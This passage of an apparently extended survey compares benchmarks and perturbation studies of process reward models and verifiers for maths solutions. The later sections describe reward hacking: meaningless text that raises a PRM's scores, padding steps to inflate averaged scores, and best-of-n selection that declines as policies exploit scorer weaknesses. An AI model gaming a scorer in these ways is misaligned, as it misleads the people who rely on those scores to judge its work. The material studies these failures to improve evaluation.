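This harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A scorer that approves everything has b = 100% and a = 0%, so its F1 is 0%. With b = 90% and a = 30%, F1 is 45%.

### From school problems to olympiad problems

The table gives some of the F1 scores that Zheng and colleagues published in December 2024. The first four scorers are PRMs, and the other three are general language models that the team prompted to act as generative verifiers.

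| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

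Every scorer did worse on the olympiad sets than on GSM8K, but the drop varied widely. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B lost half its score between GSM8K and Omni-MATH, and Skywork-PRM-7B lost 70%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, lost about an eighth.

Some of the drop comes from longer solutions. Correct solutions average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench, and a scorer fails a correct solution if it wrongly flags even one step. If it wrongly flags 5% of good steps, independently, it will pass about 77% of correct five-step solutions and 63% of correct nine-step ones. A scorer can therefore do worse on harder problems even if it judges each step equally well. This effect is much too small to explain the results for Skywork-PRM-7B.

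The threshold may also matter. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold for the Skywork models at the value that worked best on GSM8K. If a PRM's scores are higher or lower on olympiad problems, a threshold tuned on school problems will be too low or too high. However, the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow models output verdicts without a tuned threshold, and their benchmark scores fell too.

Zheng and colleagues put much of the blame on training labels. The Math-Shepherd labels depend on the model that generated the rollouts, so they may not suit steps written by other models. The labelling method also relies on correct final answers as evidence of sound steps, and this evidence gets weaker as problems get harder. Among the ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The share rose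 with difficulty for every generator.

The best evidence that labels matter comes from comparing two PRMs built on Qwen2.5-Math models: Skywork-PRM-7B and one that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels. Their F1 scores on GSM8K were close, at 70.8 and 68.2 respectively, but on Omni-MATH the PRM trained on human labels scored more than twice as high. The two also differ in other ways, so labels may not explain the whole gap. Even with human labels, Zheng and colleagues' PRM lost about a third of its F1 between GSM8K and Omni-MATH.

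### A PRM that kept its lead on new exams

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) reported more encouraging results from an earlier test in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They built an ORM and a PRM on GPT-4, training the PRM on PRM800K's labels for MATH problems. They then tested both on three Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American secondary-school pupils take for university credit, and on the AMC 10 and AMC 12 maths competitions, all released after GPT-4's pre-training data was collected. For every question, each scorer chose among 100 solutions.

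| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The PRM scored highest on every exam. The ORM had slightly beaten majority voting on MATH, but it did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, and its small overall lead comes entirely from the AMC questions. The samples are small, so the PRM's lead over majority voting in physics is only two questions.

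Lightman and colleagues concluded that their PRM tolerates a modest shift. This result looks so different from the ProcessBench scores for several reasons. AP and AMC questions are much closer to MATH in difficulty than olympiad problems are. Lightman and colleagues also used the same generator for training and testing, so the solution steps differed from the training data mainly because the questions were new. ProcessBench combines harder questions with solutions from twelve models, most of which did not contribute to a given PRM's training data.

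The tasks also differ. In best-of-100, a scorer succeeds if its top-scored solution has the right final answer, even if it misjudges many of the other 99 or scored that solution highly for a bad reason. On ProcessBench, it has to locate the error. A PRM can therefore be useful for choosing answers but poor at finding mistakes. GPT-4 was also a far more capable base model than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models behind the early open PRMs.

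### Maths scorers on code

Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, tested a bigger change of subject, from maths to code. They trained one PRM on maths and another on code, both starting from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and used each to choose among programs. Averaged over four coding benchmarks, the maths PRM raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model from 54.1% to 60.0%, and the code PRM raised it to 58.5%. For the 32-billion version, the maths PRM raised accuracy from 60.8% to 65.2%, and the code PRM raised it to 64.3%.

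The maths PRM's small lead may partly reflect a weak code PRM, because language models labelled the code data, while the maths PRM's training data drew on the human labels of PRM800K. When QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the programs, selecting with either PRM gave slightly worse results on BigCodeBench than no selection. Together with the AP results, though, the experiment suggests that a good PRM's performance drops less when it moves to another subject than when it moves to much harder problems. Both favourable results come from best-of-N tests, where a scorer does not have to find the error.

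### Proofs written by stronger models

By late 2025, the solutions in ProcessBench were far weaker than those the best models could write. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, using 80 recent problems from ten olympiad-level competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam competition. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and specialists spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 of them. The specialists marked about 42% of the steps as wrong, counting any step that contained an error, depended on an earlier error or relied on a claim without enough justification.

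Pandit and colleagues tested 29 scorers. On the task of finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B dropped from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and the general-purpose Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 58.0 to 2.5. GPT-5 scored highest on Hard2Verify, at 69.7. The team describes the PRMs as well below random guessing, which it puts at 50. That baseline is right for yes-or-no verdicts, but a random guess at which of about nine steps contains the first error would be correct far less than half the time.

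Hard2Verify has harder problems than ProcessBench, but it also has stronger generators and a stricter definition of a correct step, so question shift alone cannot explain the drop. A PRM trained to judge whether a step is true may not have learned to judge whether a proof needs to justify it. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim and proved it for only a single input. The 36-billion-parameter Seed-OSS model accepted the step, but the human annotators rejected it.

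This leniency was typical. Weaker generative verifiers rejected fewer of the wrong steps and accepted more of the correct ones, and the weakest accepted nearly every step, whether correct or wrong.

Scores also depend on the prompt. When researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge every step and took the first step it rejected as its answer, its F1 for finding the first error rose from 52.5 to 62.8. The same change lowered Seed-OSS's score from 45.2 to 33.6. A ten-point gap between two generative verifiers may therefore reflect the prompt more than their ability.

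Letting a scorer reason for longer helped more reliably. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B got an F1 of 61.5 for labelling individual steps at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

*PRMBench* (2025) is another benchmark for step-level scoring, with tests grouped under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. A language model inserted errors into correct solutions to create the test cases. This gives precise control over the errors, but Pandit and colleagues object that inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own.

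### Results from autumn 2026

The scores above are for models from 2024 and 2025. On ProcessBench, o1-mini averaged 87.9 in December 2024, which left little room for stronger generative verifiers to show an improvement. Specialised PRMs have improved less. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) introduced a PRM that beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 4.2% on the MATH part of ProcessBench, but the older Qwen model, trained on far more step labels, still had the best overall score in that comparison.

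The most informative recent figures on harder problems come from *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which measures how many wrong solutions a scorer can reject while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones. This measure is practical for research mathematics, where correct solutions are rare and discarding one is a serious loss. The paper's baseline samples several verdicts on each solution and rejects the solution if the share of negative verdicts passes a threshold.

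| Scorer, using repeated verdicts | H2V (apparently Hard2Verify) | Putnam100 | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.2% | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| gpt-5-mini | 82.9% | 58.1% | 42.6% |

Putnam100 contains competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval consists of research-level maths. On the research problems, even the better baseline accepted more than half of the wrong solutions. A method that searches for possible errors and then checks each one separately did better, with best results of 86%, 90% and 62% on the three sets.

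Nie and colleagues deliberately chose weaker models as scorers, because the newest ones might simply solve the problems themselves, so these numbers do not show the limits of AI in late 2026. But the numbers are optimistic in one respect, because the researchers picked the threshold for each benchmark using the same solutions on which they report results. On a new kind of problem, a developer would have to set the threshold with few or no labelled solutions.

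### Better generators make mistakes that are harder to spot

An experiment that isolates step shift has to keep the problems fixed and change only the model that writes the solutions. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. Every model solved problems and also judged the solutions of all the others, acting as a generative verifier without a reference answer. The maths part covered 2,347 problems from eight datasets. Each model wrote 64 solutions per problem, and the verifiers judged up to eight of them.

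The team compared how often verifiers caught each generator's mistakes, using only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 verifier rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B and 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Gupta and Joshi cite this drop in their survey. Qwen3-32B belongs to the same model family as that verifier, which might make its errors harder for the verifier to detect, but the pattern held for nearly all verifiers. It also held on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and logic, and for two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before judging.

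Wrong solutions from weak generators tend to be easy to spot because they contradict themselves, contain arithmetic mistakes or never state a final answer. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to look for such surface errors in nearly 99,000 wrong responses and found fewer as the generators improved. A strong generator is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently to a wrong conclusion.

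The ceiling formula shows how much this matters. Suppose half of a policy's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts 90% of those. If it also rejects 68% of the wrong ones, 74% of accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 24 percentage points. If it rejects only 17%, the gain is 2 points. In the experiments, filtering with a verifier could remove much of the accuracy gap between two generators. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B, but only 2.5 points more accurate after GPT-4o had filtered both models' solutions.

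Much stronger models show a similar pattern. On Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge their own and each other's work. All three found errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, easiest to catch. Both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble with errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini also rejected correct steps more often when they came from GPT-5, accepting 85% of them compared with 93% of its own.

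### Why hard problems cause false rejections

Zhou and colleagues also sorted their problems by difficulty, measured by how often the 15 models solved them. As problems got harder, verifiers rejected more correct solutions. The share of wrong solutions they caught did not change consistently with difficulty, except that the two long-reasoning models caught more errors on easier problems.

These verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a verifier that gets a hard problem wrong may reject a correct solution. Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-4o's assessments for this and found that, in 39.1% of its false rejections on hard problems, it had made a mistake in its own attempt at the solution.

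This seems to conflict with Hard2Verify, where weak scorers accept almost everything. The generators may explain much of the difference, since Hard2Verify uses only strong ones, whose errors are hard to spot. Also, 78.5% of the Hard2Verify solutions answer open-ended questions, many of which ask for a proof. A verifier that cannot compare final answers has one less basis for rejecting a solution, whether or not the solution is sound.

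If verifiers rely on solving the problem, better problem solvers should be better scorers. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) found a correlation of 0.83 between ability on MATH and performance on RewardMATH, a benchmark for reward models, across eight open Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Zhou and colleagues also found a strong overall correlation, but it varied with difficulty and was above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty. On hard maths problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65%. Accuracy here is the average of the shares of correct solutions accepted and wrong ones rejected, so guessing would give 50%. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter verifier with GPT-4o brought little extra benefit on the hardest problems or with the strongest generators, where neither verifier helped much.

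On easy problems, solving ability did not reliably predict verification accuracy either, but for a different reason. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest maths problems, yet their accuracy as verifiers differed by about 10 points, so knowing the right answer was evidently not enough to judge every solution correctly.

### Labels that depend less on the policy

*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* tries to make Monte Carlo labels depend less on the policy that completes the solutions. For each step, the method samples 16 completions from the original policy. If q is the share that reaches the right answer, the label is

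$$r=\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\left(1-q+q\,e^{\eta}\right),$$

where η is a setting that determines how much weight successful completions get. When η is close to zero, r is close to q, the ordinary soft label. When η is very large, r approaches 1 for any step with at least one success, as with a hard label.

The researchers used η = 2 for data from a Mistral model and η = 10 for data from a DeepSeek model. A step with 2 successes in 16 continuations has a soft label of 0.125, which rises to 0.29 with η = 2 and 0.79 with η = 10. A correct step that a weak policy can rarely finish therefore gets more credit, which should help when a stronger policy writes the solutions. But the formula also gives more credit to a false step that the policy occasionally corrects. The false step "x = 25", from which one continuation in eight recovered, would also get 0.79 with η = 10.

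In best-of-N tests, the new labels improved accuracy over earlier PRMs by 1% on GSM8K and 2% to 3% on MATH. These overall figures do not measure the effect on step shift separately.

### When style gives the answer away

A benchmark can also make scorers look better than they are. *RewardBench* (2024) tests reward models on chat, safety and reasoning by giving them a good and a bad response to each prompt. In the maths part, as *AceMath* (2024) explains, a person wrote the correct solution and GPT-4 wrote the wrong one. Human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed, so a scorer can do well by recognising the style without checking the maths. Accuracy on this part passed 95%.

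*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardMATH, a benchmark designed to remove that shortcut. It pairs one correct solution to each MATH problem with nine wrong ones. GPT-4 rewrote the correct solutions and various models produced the wrong ones, so all ten are machine-written. A scorer passes a problem only if it ranks the correct solution above all nine wrong ones. Most reward models of 2024 passed around 30% of the problems or fewer.

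The two percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing gives 50% on RewardBench and 10% on RewardMATH. A scorer that wins each comparison 95% of the time, independently, will win all nine about 63% of the time. The nine comparisons share the same correct solution, which makes winning all of them somewhat more likely. The stricter format could therefore lower a score of 95% to the low sixties, but not to 30%. The rest of the drop must come from harder comparisons, as expected when style no longer helps.

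Kim and colleagues then tested which benchmark better predicts how a reward model performs in use. RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of policies optimised against each reward model, while RewardBench scores barely correlated with them. The project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* describes best-of-N experiments on solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, in which reward models with higher RewardMATH scores showed less overoptimisation. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, a small model near the top of RewardBench, was among those for which the true quality of the selected solutions fell quickly as selection increased. On RewardMATH, it ranked below the model that came last on RewardBench.

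This is good evidence against RewardBench's maths part, but the evidence for RewardMATH comes from its own paper's experiments with models from 2024. RewardMATH's strict format also penalises ties. Most of the general language models tested as judges scored close to zero, largely because they gave all ten solutions the same mark. Such a judge cannot rank solutions, though it might distinguish them better on a finer scale.

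Scores have continued to fall on newer benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to the general benchmark that uses new prompts from people. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and their scores correlated well with usefulness in practice. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues warn in *reWordBench* that progress on standard reward benchmarks may partly be overfitting. *Reward Under Attack* addresses a related concern by making eight kinds of controlled changes to ProcessBench solutions.

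### What fixed test sets leave unmeasured

Even a well-designed benchmark measures a scorer only on solutions collected beforehand. Reinforcement learning may change the policy until it writes solutions unlike any in the benchmark. ProcessBench contains solutions from twelve models from 2024, but none from a policy that learned during training to exploit a particular PRM's weaknesses.

Average accuracy also only weakly predicts results under optimisation. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy produced different policies, and accuracy did not fully reflect overoptimisation. This agrees with the proof by Dorner and colleagues that scorers can look identical at small sampling budgets but diverge at larger ones.

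These benchmarks are also limited by their size. RewardMATH's ten solutions per problem resemble best-of-10 sampling, but developers may sample thousands. Even if a PRM caught the error in all 759 faulty Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench, its true miss rate could be as high as 0.4% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the PRM would have about a 98% chance of missing the error in at least one of a thousand wrong solutions.

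## Controlled changes to solutions: style, logic and meaningless text

Two solutions in a benchmark usually differ in many ways at once, so a low score for one of them may reflect its length, its layout or its mathematics. A controlled test takes one solution, changes a single property and scores both versions. If R is the score of the original and R′ the score of the changed version, the result is

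$$\Delta R = R' - R .$$

ΔR should be close to zero if an edit doesn't change the mathematics, and well below zero if it makes the solution wrong. If the original solution scored only 0.1, though, its score can't fall much.

### Eight changes and two PRMs

*Reward Under Attack*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, applies this design to two 7-billion-parameter PRMs. The team had GPT-4o alter ProcessBench solutions or their questions in eight ways, four harmless and four harmful, and released the pairs as PRM-BiasBench. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B estimates a solution's chance of success, so the team used its score for the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is meant to find the first wrong step, so they used its lowest step score.

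The table gives the average ΔR for each change. The examples show what each change would do to the sound solution of the Jeff and Brad problem.

| Change | Example | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Together that is 5x = 100" becomes "Their shares add up to 5x = 100" | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | "So x = 20" becomes "Now divide both sides by 5, which gives x = 20" | −0.01 | −0.03 |
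| Fewer words | "Brad gets x and Jeff gets 4x" becomes "Brad: x, Jeff: 4x" | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | "5x = 100, so x = 20" becomes "x = 20, since 5x = 100" | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swapped question | The solution now follows a question about two ropes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changed numbers | The question now says 300 dollars, but the solution still uses 100 | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption | A step now adds "assuming that Brad gets more than 50 dollars" | −0.78 | −0.15 |
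| Removed question | The PRM sees only the solution | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The four harmless changes barely affected either PRM's scores. Changed numbers and false assumptions had a strong effect on the Qwen PRM's scores and a much weaker one on the Skywork PRM's.

The paper's results on swapped questions contradict each other. According to its text and a histogram, the Skywork PRM reliably penalises them, most often by about 0.8, while the Qwen PRM mostly misses them. The averages in the table suggest the opposite. For the Skywork PRM, the paper reports an average of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of the values can be −0.8 or lower. It is therefore unclear which PRM handles swapped questions better.

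There is a similar conflict over false assumptions. One caption says that the Qwen PRM misses them, but its score fell by 0.78 on average. The main text describes two clusters of results, one near −1 and one near zero. These clusters would fit the average if the PRM caught roughly four fifths of the false assumptions and missed the rest.

### Do these PRMs only detect fluency?

The conference's lay summary of *Reward Under Attack* concludes that current PRMs act more like detectors of fluent writing than checkers of reasoning. The paper's results don't support the strong form of this claim. Changing the numbers in a question but not the solution lowered the Qwen PRM's score by 0.85 and the Skywork PRM's by 0.45, whereas a scorer that responded only to fluency would have given the same score.

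A PRM could still pass this test without doing any mathematics, by detecting that 300 appears in the question and 100 in the solution. An ordinary mistake inside a step, such as x = 25, would test reasoning most directly, but none of the eight changes introduces one.

The Skywork PRM's scores change little when false assumptions are added, but this is also not necessarily a serious failure. The paper's example adds an unsupported assumption about the size of two numbers to a step. If later steps never use it, the solution can still reach the right answer. A strict PRM should reject the step, but a scorer that estimates the chance of success need not lower its score much.

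The team's checks on the altered solutions may also have favoured its conclusion. GPT-4o checked the pairs, but people reviewed only those where the score had moved by more than 0.5. They could therefore remove a faulty rephrasing that had caused a large fall in the score, but not a harmless inserted assumption that had barely changed it. This would make the PRMs look less sensitive to both wording and logic than they are.

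The evidence does support a weaker claim, that both PRMs respond to some signs of bad reasoning and overlook others that a person would notice at once. The Qwen PRM lowered its score by only 0.32 on average when the solution answered a completely different question, less than half as much as it did for changed numbers.

### Harmless changes that do move scores

Other harmless edits have larger effects than rephrasing. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions, about half of which contained a planted error. They added redundant restatements, reordered steps where the logic allowed it, or inserted phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition".

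The restatements raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than a tenth for 47.6% of the solutions. But Shihab and colleagues averaged the step scores, while *Reward Under Attack* used the lowest one. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, adding m steps with an average score of r′ changes the overall average by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(r'-r).$$

Padding can therefore inflate an average as well as a sum, even when the PRM scores every step sensibly. The wrong Jeff and Brad solution has step scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.1 and 0.6. Adding four restatements that score 0.95 each raises its average from 0.65 to 0.80 and leaves its minimum at 0.1. A relative threshold also counts tiny absolute changes, such as a rise from 0.05 to 0.06.

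Moving whole steps had the largest effect on Math-Shepherd's PRM, lowering the correlation between its scores and correctness from 0.38 to 0.23. Some of that drop may be justified, because human checkers found that 11.3% of the reordered solutions in a sample were no longer valid. The team removed those solutions, but others may remain in the unchecked data. Confident phrases had little effect on any of the PRMs. None of the three changes had much effect on a general Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that was simply asked to judge each solution.

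Reward models can be more sensitive to a solution's layout than to its wording. In RewardBench's maths part, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, a general reward model's accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. By contrast, one reward model they trained lost about 5 percentage points on paraphrased reasoning problems, compared with about 22 on average under their other changes.

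A near-zero result for rephrasing therefore applies only to the kinds of rewording that GPT-4o produced, and does not show that a scorer ignores style in general.

### Removing or altering the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much reward models' scores depend on the question. They used two Skywork PRMs, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two RLHFlow models, an ORM and a PRM, both built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

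For the smaller Skywork PRM, the experiments measured how far scores moved in either direction. Removing the question changed scores least, swapping it for another question changed them more, and altering its numbers changed them most, especially on GSM8K. Removing the second half of a solution often had a larger effect than removing the first half, and leaving only the final answer had the largest effect of all the cuts.

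Xu and colleagues take the effect of missing steps as a sign that scorers rely on familiar patterns of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that an incomplete solution deserves a different score, since it may leave the question unanswered or depend on steps that have been removed.

They then repeated best-of-N with altered inputs. The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy with eight samples per problem, averaged over four maths datasets. Without selection, the policy got 24.8% of the problems right.

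| What the scorer saw | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the full solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| The full solution without the question | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| The question and the second half of the solution | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| The question and the first half of the solution | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| The full solution with another problem's question | 24.0% | 23.2% |

Removing the question reduced the gain from selection with the ORM from 10.4 points to 7.4, a loss of nearly a third. The PRM lost nearly a quarter of its gain, although Xu and colleagues describe the loss from removing the question as minor. With a stronger policy, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, removing the question lowered the gain by less than half a point at 16 samples, but the entire gain from selection was only 2 to 3 points.

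Xu and colleagues use "consistency, not causality" to mean that scorers reward a solution for being internally consistent and matching its question, without checking whether the reasoning follows from the problem. The experiments give stronger evidence that scorers reward consistency than that they fail to check the reasoning. A scorer that checked the reasoning perfectly would also penalise swapped questions and changed numbers. It could also rank many solutions without the question, because solutions often restate the facts they use and arithmetic mistakes are visible without it.

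Errors are harder to detect when a solution misreads the problem but reasons correctly from there. For example, a solver might read "four times as much" as "four dollars more", write 2x + 4 = 100, find x = 48 and get 52 dollars for Jeff. Each step follows from the one before, so a scorer can find the mistake only by comparing the solution with the question. Xu and colleagues did not test such cases separately, so their results can't show how often scorers miss them.

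### Wrong steps that get high scores

PRMBench tests reasoning more directly, because its altered solutions contain wrong steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses it to separate the two kinds of error that scorers make.

| Scorer | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
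| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |

The Qwen PRM accepted 69% of the wrong steps, and ReasonEval accepted even more. This bias is common, but the generative verifier GenPRM made the opposite error and rejected nearly half of the correct steps. *PRMBench* itself reports that a 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM accepted only 30% of correct steps. That figure is doubtful because the overall score beside it is 36.2, whereas the Skywork PRM's overall score in the main results is 65.1.

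PRMBench also counts redundant and circular steps as errors, although a redundant step can be true. These make up roughly a quarter of the steps labelled wrong. Even if the Qwen PRM accepted all of them, it would still have had to accept well over half of the other wrong steps to reach 69%, so the definition of an error cannot fully explain the bias.

The Qwen PRM also handled some kinds of error better than others. On PRMBench's combined measure, which reflects performance on both right and wrong steps, it scored 78.5 when the wrong step was stated with great confidence, 71.8 when a step contradicted known facts, and 57.6 when a necessary condition was left out.

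The same PRM did better on mistakes that models made on their own. Agrawal and colleagues found that it located the first error in at least two thirds of the faulty solutions in the GSM8K and MATH parts of ProcessBench. Some of the 69% may therefore be due to the particular errors that GPT-4o planted.

Agrawal and colleagues partly blame the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout, because a wrong solution often contains many correct steps before its first mistake. A model trained on such data can learn to expect correct steps. When the team fine-tuned the Qwen PRM on matched pairs of right and wrong steps with the usual training objective, the share of wrong steps it accepted fell only to 67.3%. Balancing the labels did not remove the bias, so the team also changed the training objective.

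A scorer can also detect a planted error because it contradicts later steps. If someone changes x = 20 to x = 25 but leaves "4 × 20 = 80" in the next step, the scorer can spot the contradiction without knowing which value is right. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, avoid this in logic problems. Their program inserts an error, uses a symbolic prover to check that the new step does not follow from the earlier ones, and recomputes everything after it so that the later steps are consistent with the error.

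On 100 such solutions with 7 to 10 steps, GPT-4o found the first error 16% of the time, GPT-5 57.5% and Gemini 3.1 82.5%. Kimi K2.5, also newer than GPT-4o, found it only 10.3% of the time. This is a small test outside mathematics, but it suggests that some newer general models are much better than GPT-4o at finding errors that leave no contradiction. The results for 7-billion-parameter PRMs don't establish a limit on what scorers can do.

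### From a weakness to an exploit

*Reward Under Attack* also reports an automated search for meaningless text that raises the scores of faulty solutions. The search worked on a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, barely worked on the 7-billion version and failed on the Qwen PRM.

Controlled changes can show which cues a scorer uses, but not whether a policy will learn to exploit them. A policy can't change the question, so it gains little from a PRM's weakness with swapped questions unless it learns to answer every question with the same text. It can easily add restatements, but this helps only if the method of combining step scores rewards them. Plausible wrong steps are a more serious risk because the policy may already produce them before training.

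A PRM can also be better than another at detecting errors without being better at selecting answers. *PRMBench* compared seven PRMs on both tasks, using each to choose among eight solutions written by a QwQ model. Their rankings on the two tasks were essentially unrelated. Math-Shepherd's PRM had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven, 47.0 against 65.5 for the Qwen PRM, but it selected correct answers slightly more often, 74.3% of the time against 73.4%. The selection accuracies of all seven PRMs were within 2.4 percentage points of each other, so chance could easily have changed their order on that task.

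Training can also reveal a sensitivity to rephrasing that barely shows in ordinary solutions. Rephrasing lowered the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average in PRM-BiasBench, but it caused a much larger drop when the same team rephrased solutions from a policy trained to maximize scores from the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

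## Search experiments: when more samples or candidates stop helping

Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K began to fall when their scorer chose from more than 400 solutions per problem. They suggested that past this point the risk of including a wrong solution that the scorer rates too highly outweighs the benefit of having more correct ones. They used 100 solutions in most of their experiments, which gave most of the gain with a quarter of the computation needed for 400.

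They also tried letting several of the highest-ranked solutions vote on the final answer, instead of returning only the top-ranked one. With 100 solutions, it worked best to let the top three to five vote, and with 3,200, about the top 30. Like the score-weighted vote described earlier, this protects against a single overrated solution, but not when the scorer overrates many solutions that share the same wrong answer.

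The decline can also begin far later than 400 samples, as the results of Yano and colleagues showed.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain the pattern without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. They replace each score with its percentile u, so a solution with u = 0.9 outscores 90% of the policy's solutions. Let r(u) be the true quality of solutions at that percentile. In maths, this could be the share of them that are correct. The top percentile among n random solutions has the density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the expected quality of the solution that best-of-n returns is

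$$f(n)=\int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du .$$

Treating n as a continuous number, the rate of change is

$$f'(n)=\int_0^1 r(u)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\ln u\right)n\,u^{n-1}\,du .$$

The bracket is negative for percentiles below e^(−1/n) and positive above it, so raising n moves weight from solutions below this point to solutions above it. The point is at about the 90th percentile when n is 10 and the 99th when n is 100. If a scorer separates good solutions from bad ones over most of its range but fails within the top 1%, it can be useful with ten samples and harmful with several hundred.

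Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial case in which an answer's quality is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is the percentile of its reward score, written as a fraction. Quality is scaled to peak at 1, which happens at about the 92nd percentile, and it falls to zero at the top. When the highest-scoring sample is chosen, their formula gives an expected quality of 0.19 with one sample, 0.68 with 12 or 13, and 0.27 with 100.

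They call reward hacking inevitable, but they derive four patterns, only one of which is a rise followed by a fall. Yano and colleagues found the same four patterns in the contest between top scores. The rise and fall occurs when quality increases with the score among low scores and decreases with it among high scores.

Their theorem that f(n) has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality is also too broad. Suppose all solutions between the 50th and 80th percentiles are correct, all those above the 99th are correct, and the rest are wrong. Accuracy is then 31% with one sample, 42% with three, 18% with 15 and 99% with 500, so it turns twice. The conclusion holds if r(u) itself turns at most once, which is plausible for many scorers, but a developer would need to check it.

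### Choosing how strongly to select

If accuracy has a single peak, the best n is where f′(n) equals zero. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, estimates this n from a sample of solutions that have both a scorer's grade and a true grade. It converts the scorer's grades to percentiles, uses the sample to estimate the integral for f′(n), and searches for the n that makes it zero. The developer needs the true grades only once, for this calibration, and in maths an answer checker can supply them for problems with known answers.

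HedgeTune can also keep n fixed and make the choice less strict. In *soft best-of-n*, the system picks solution i, with score sᵢ, with probability

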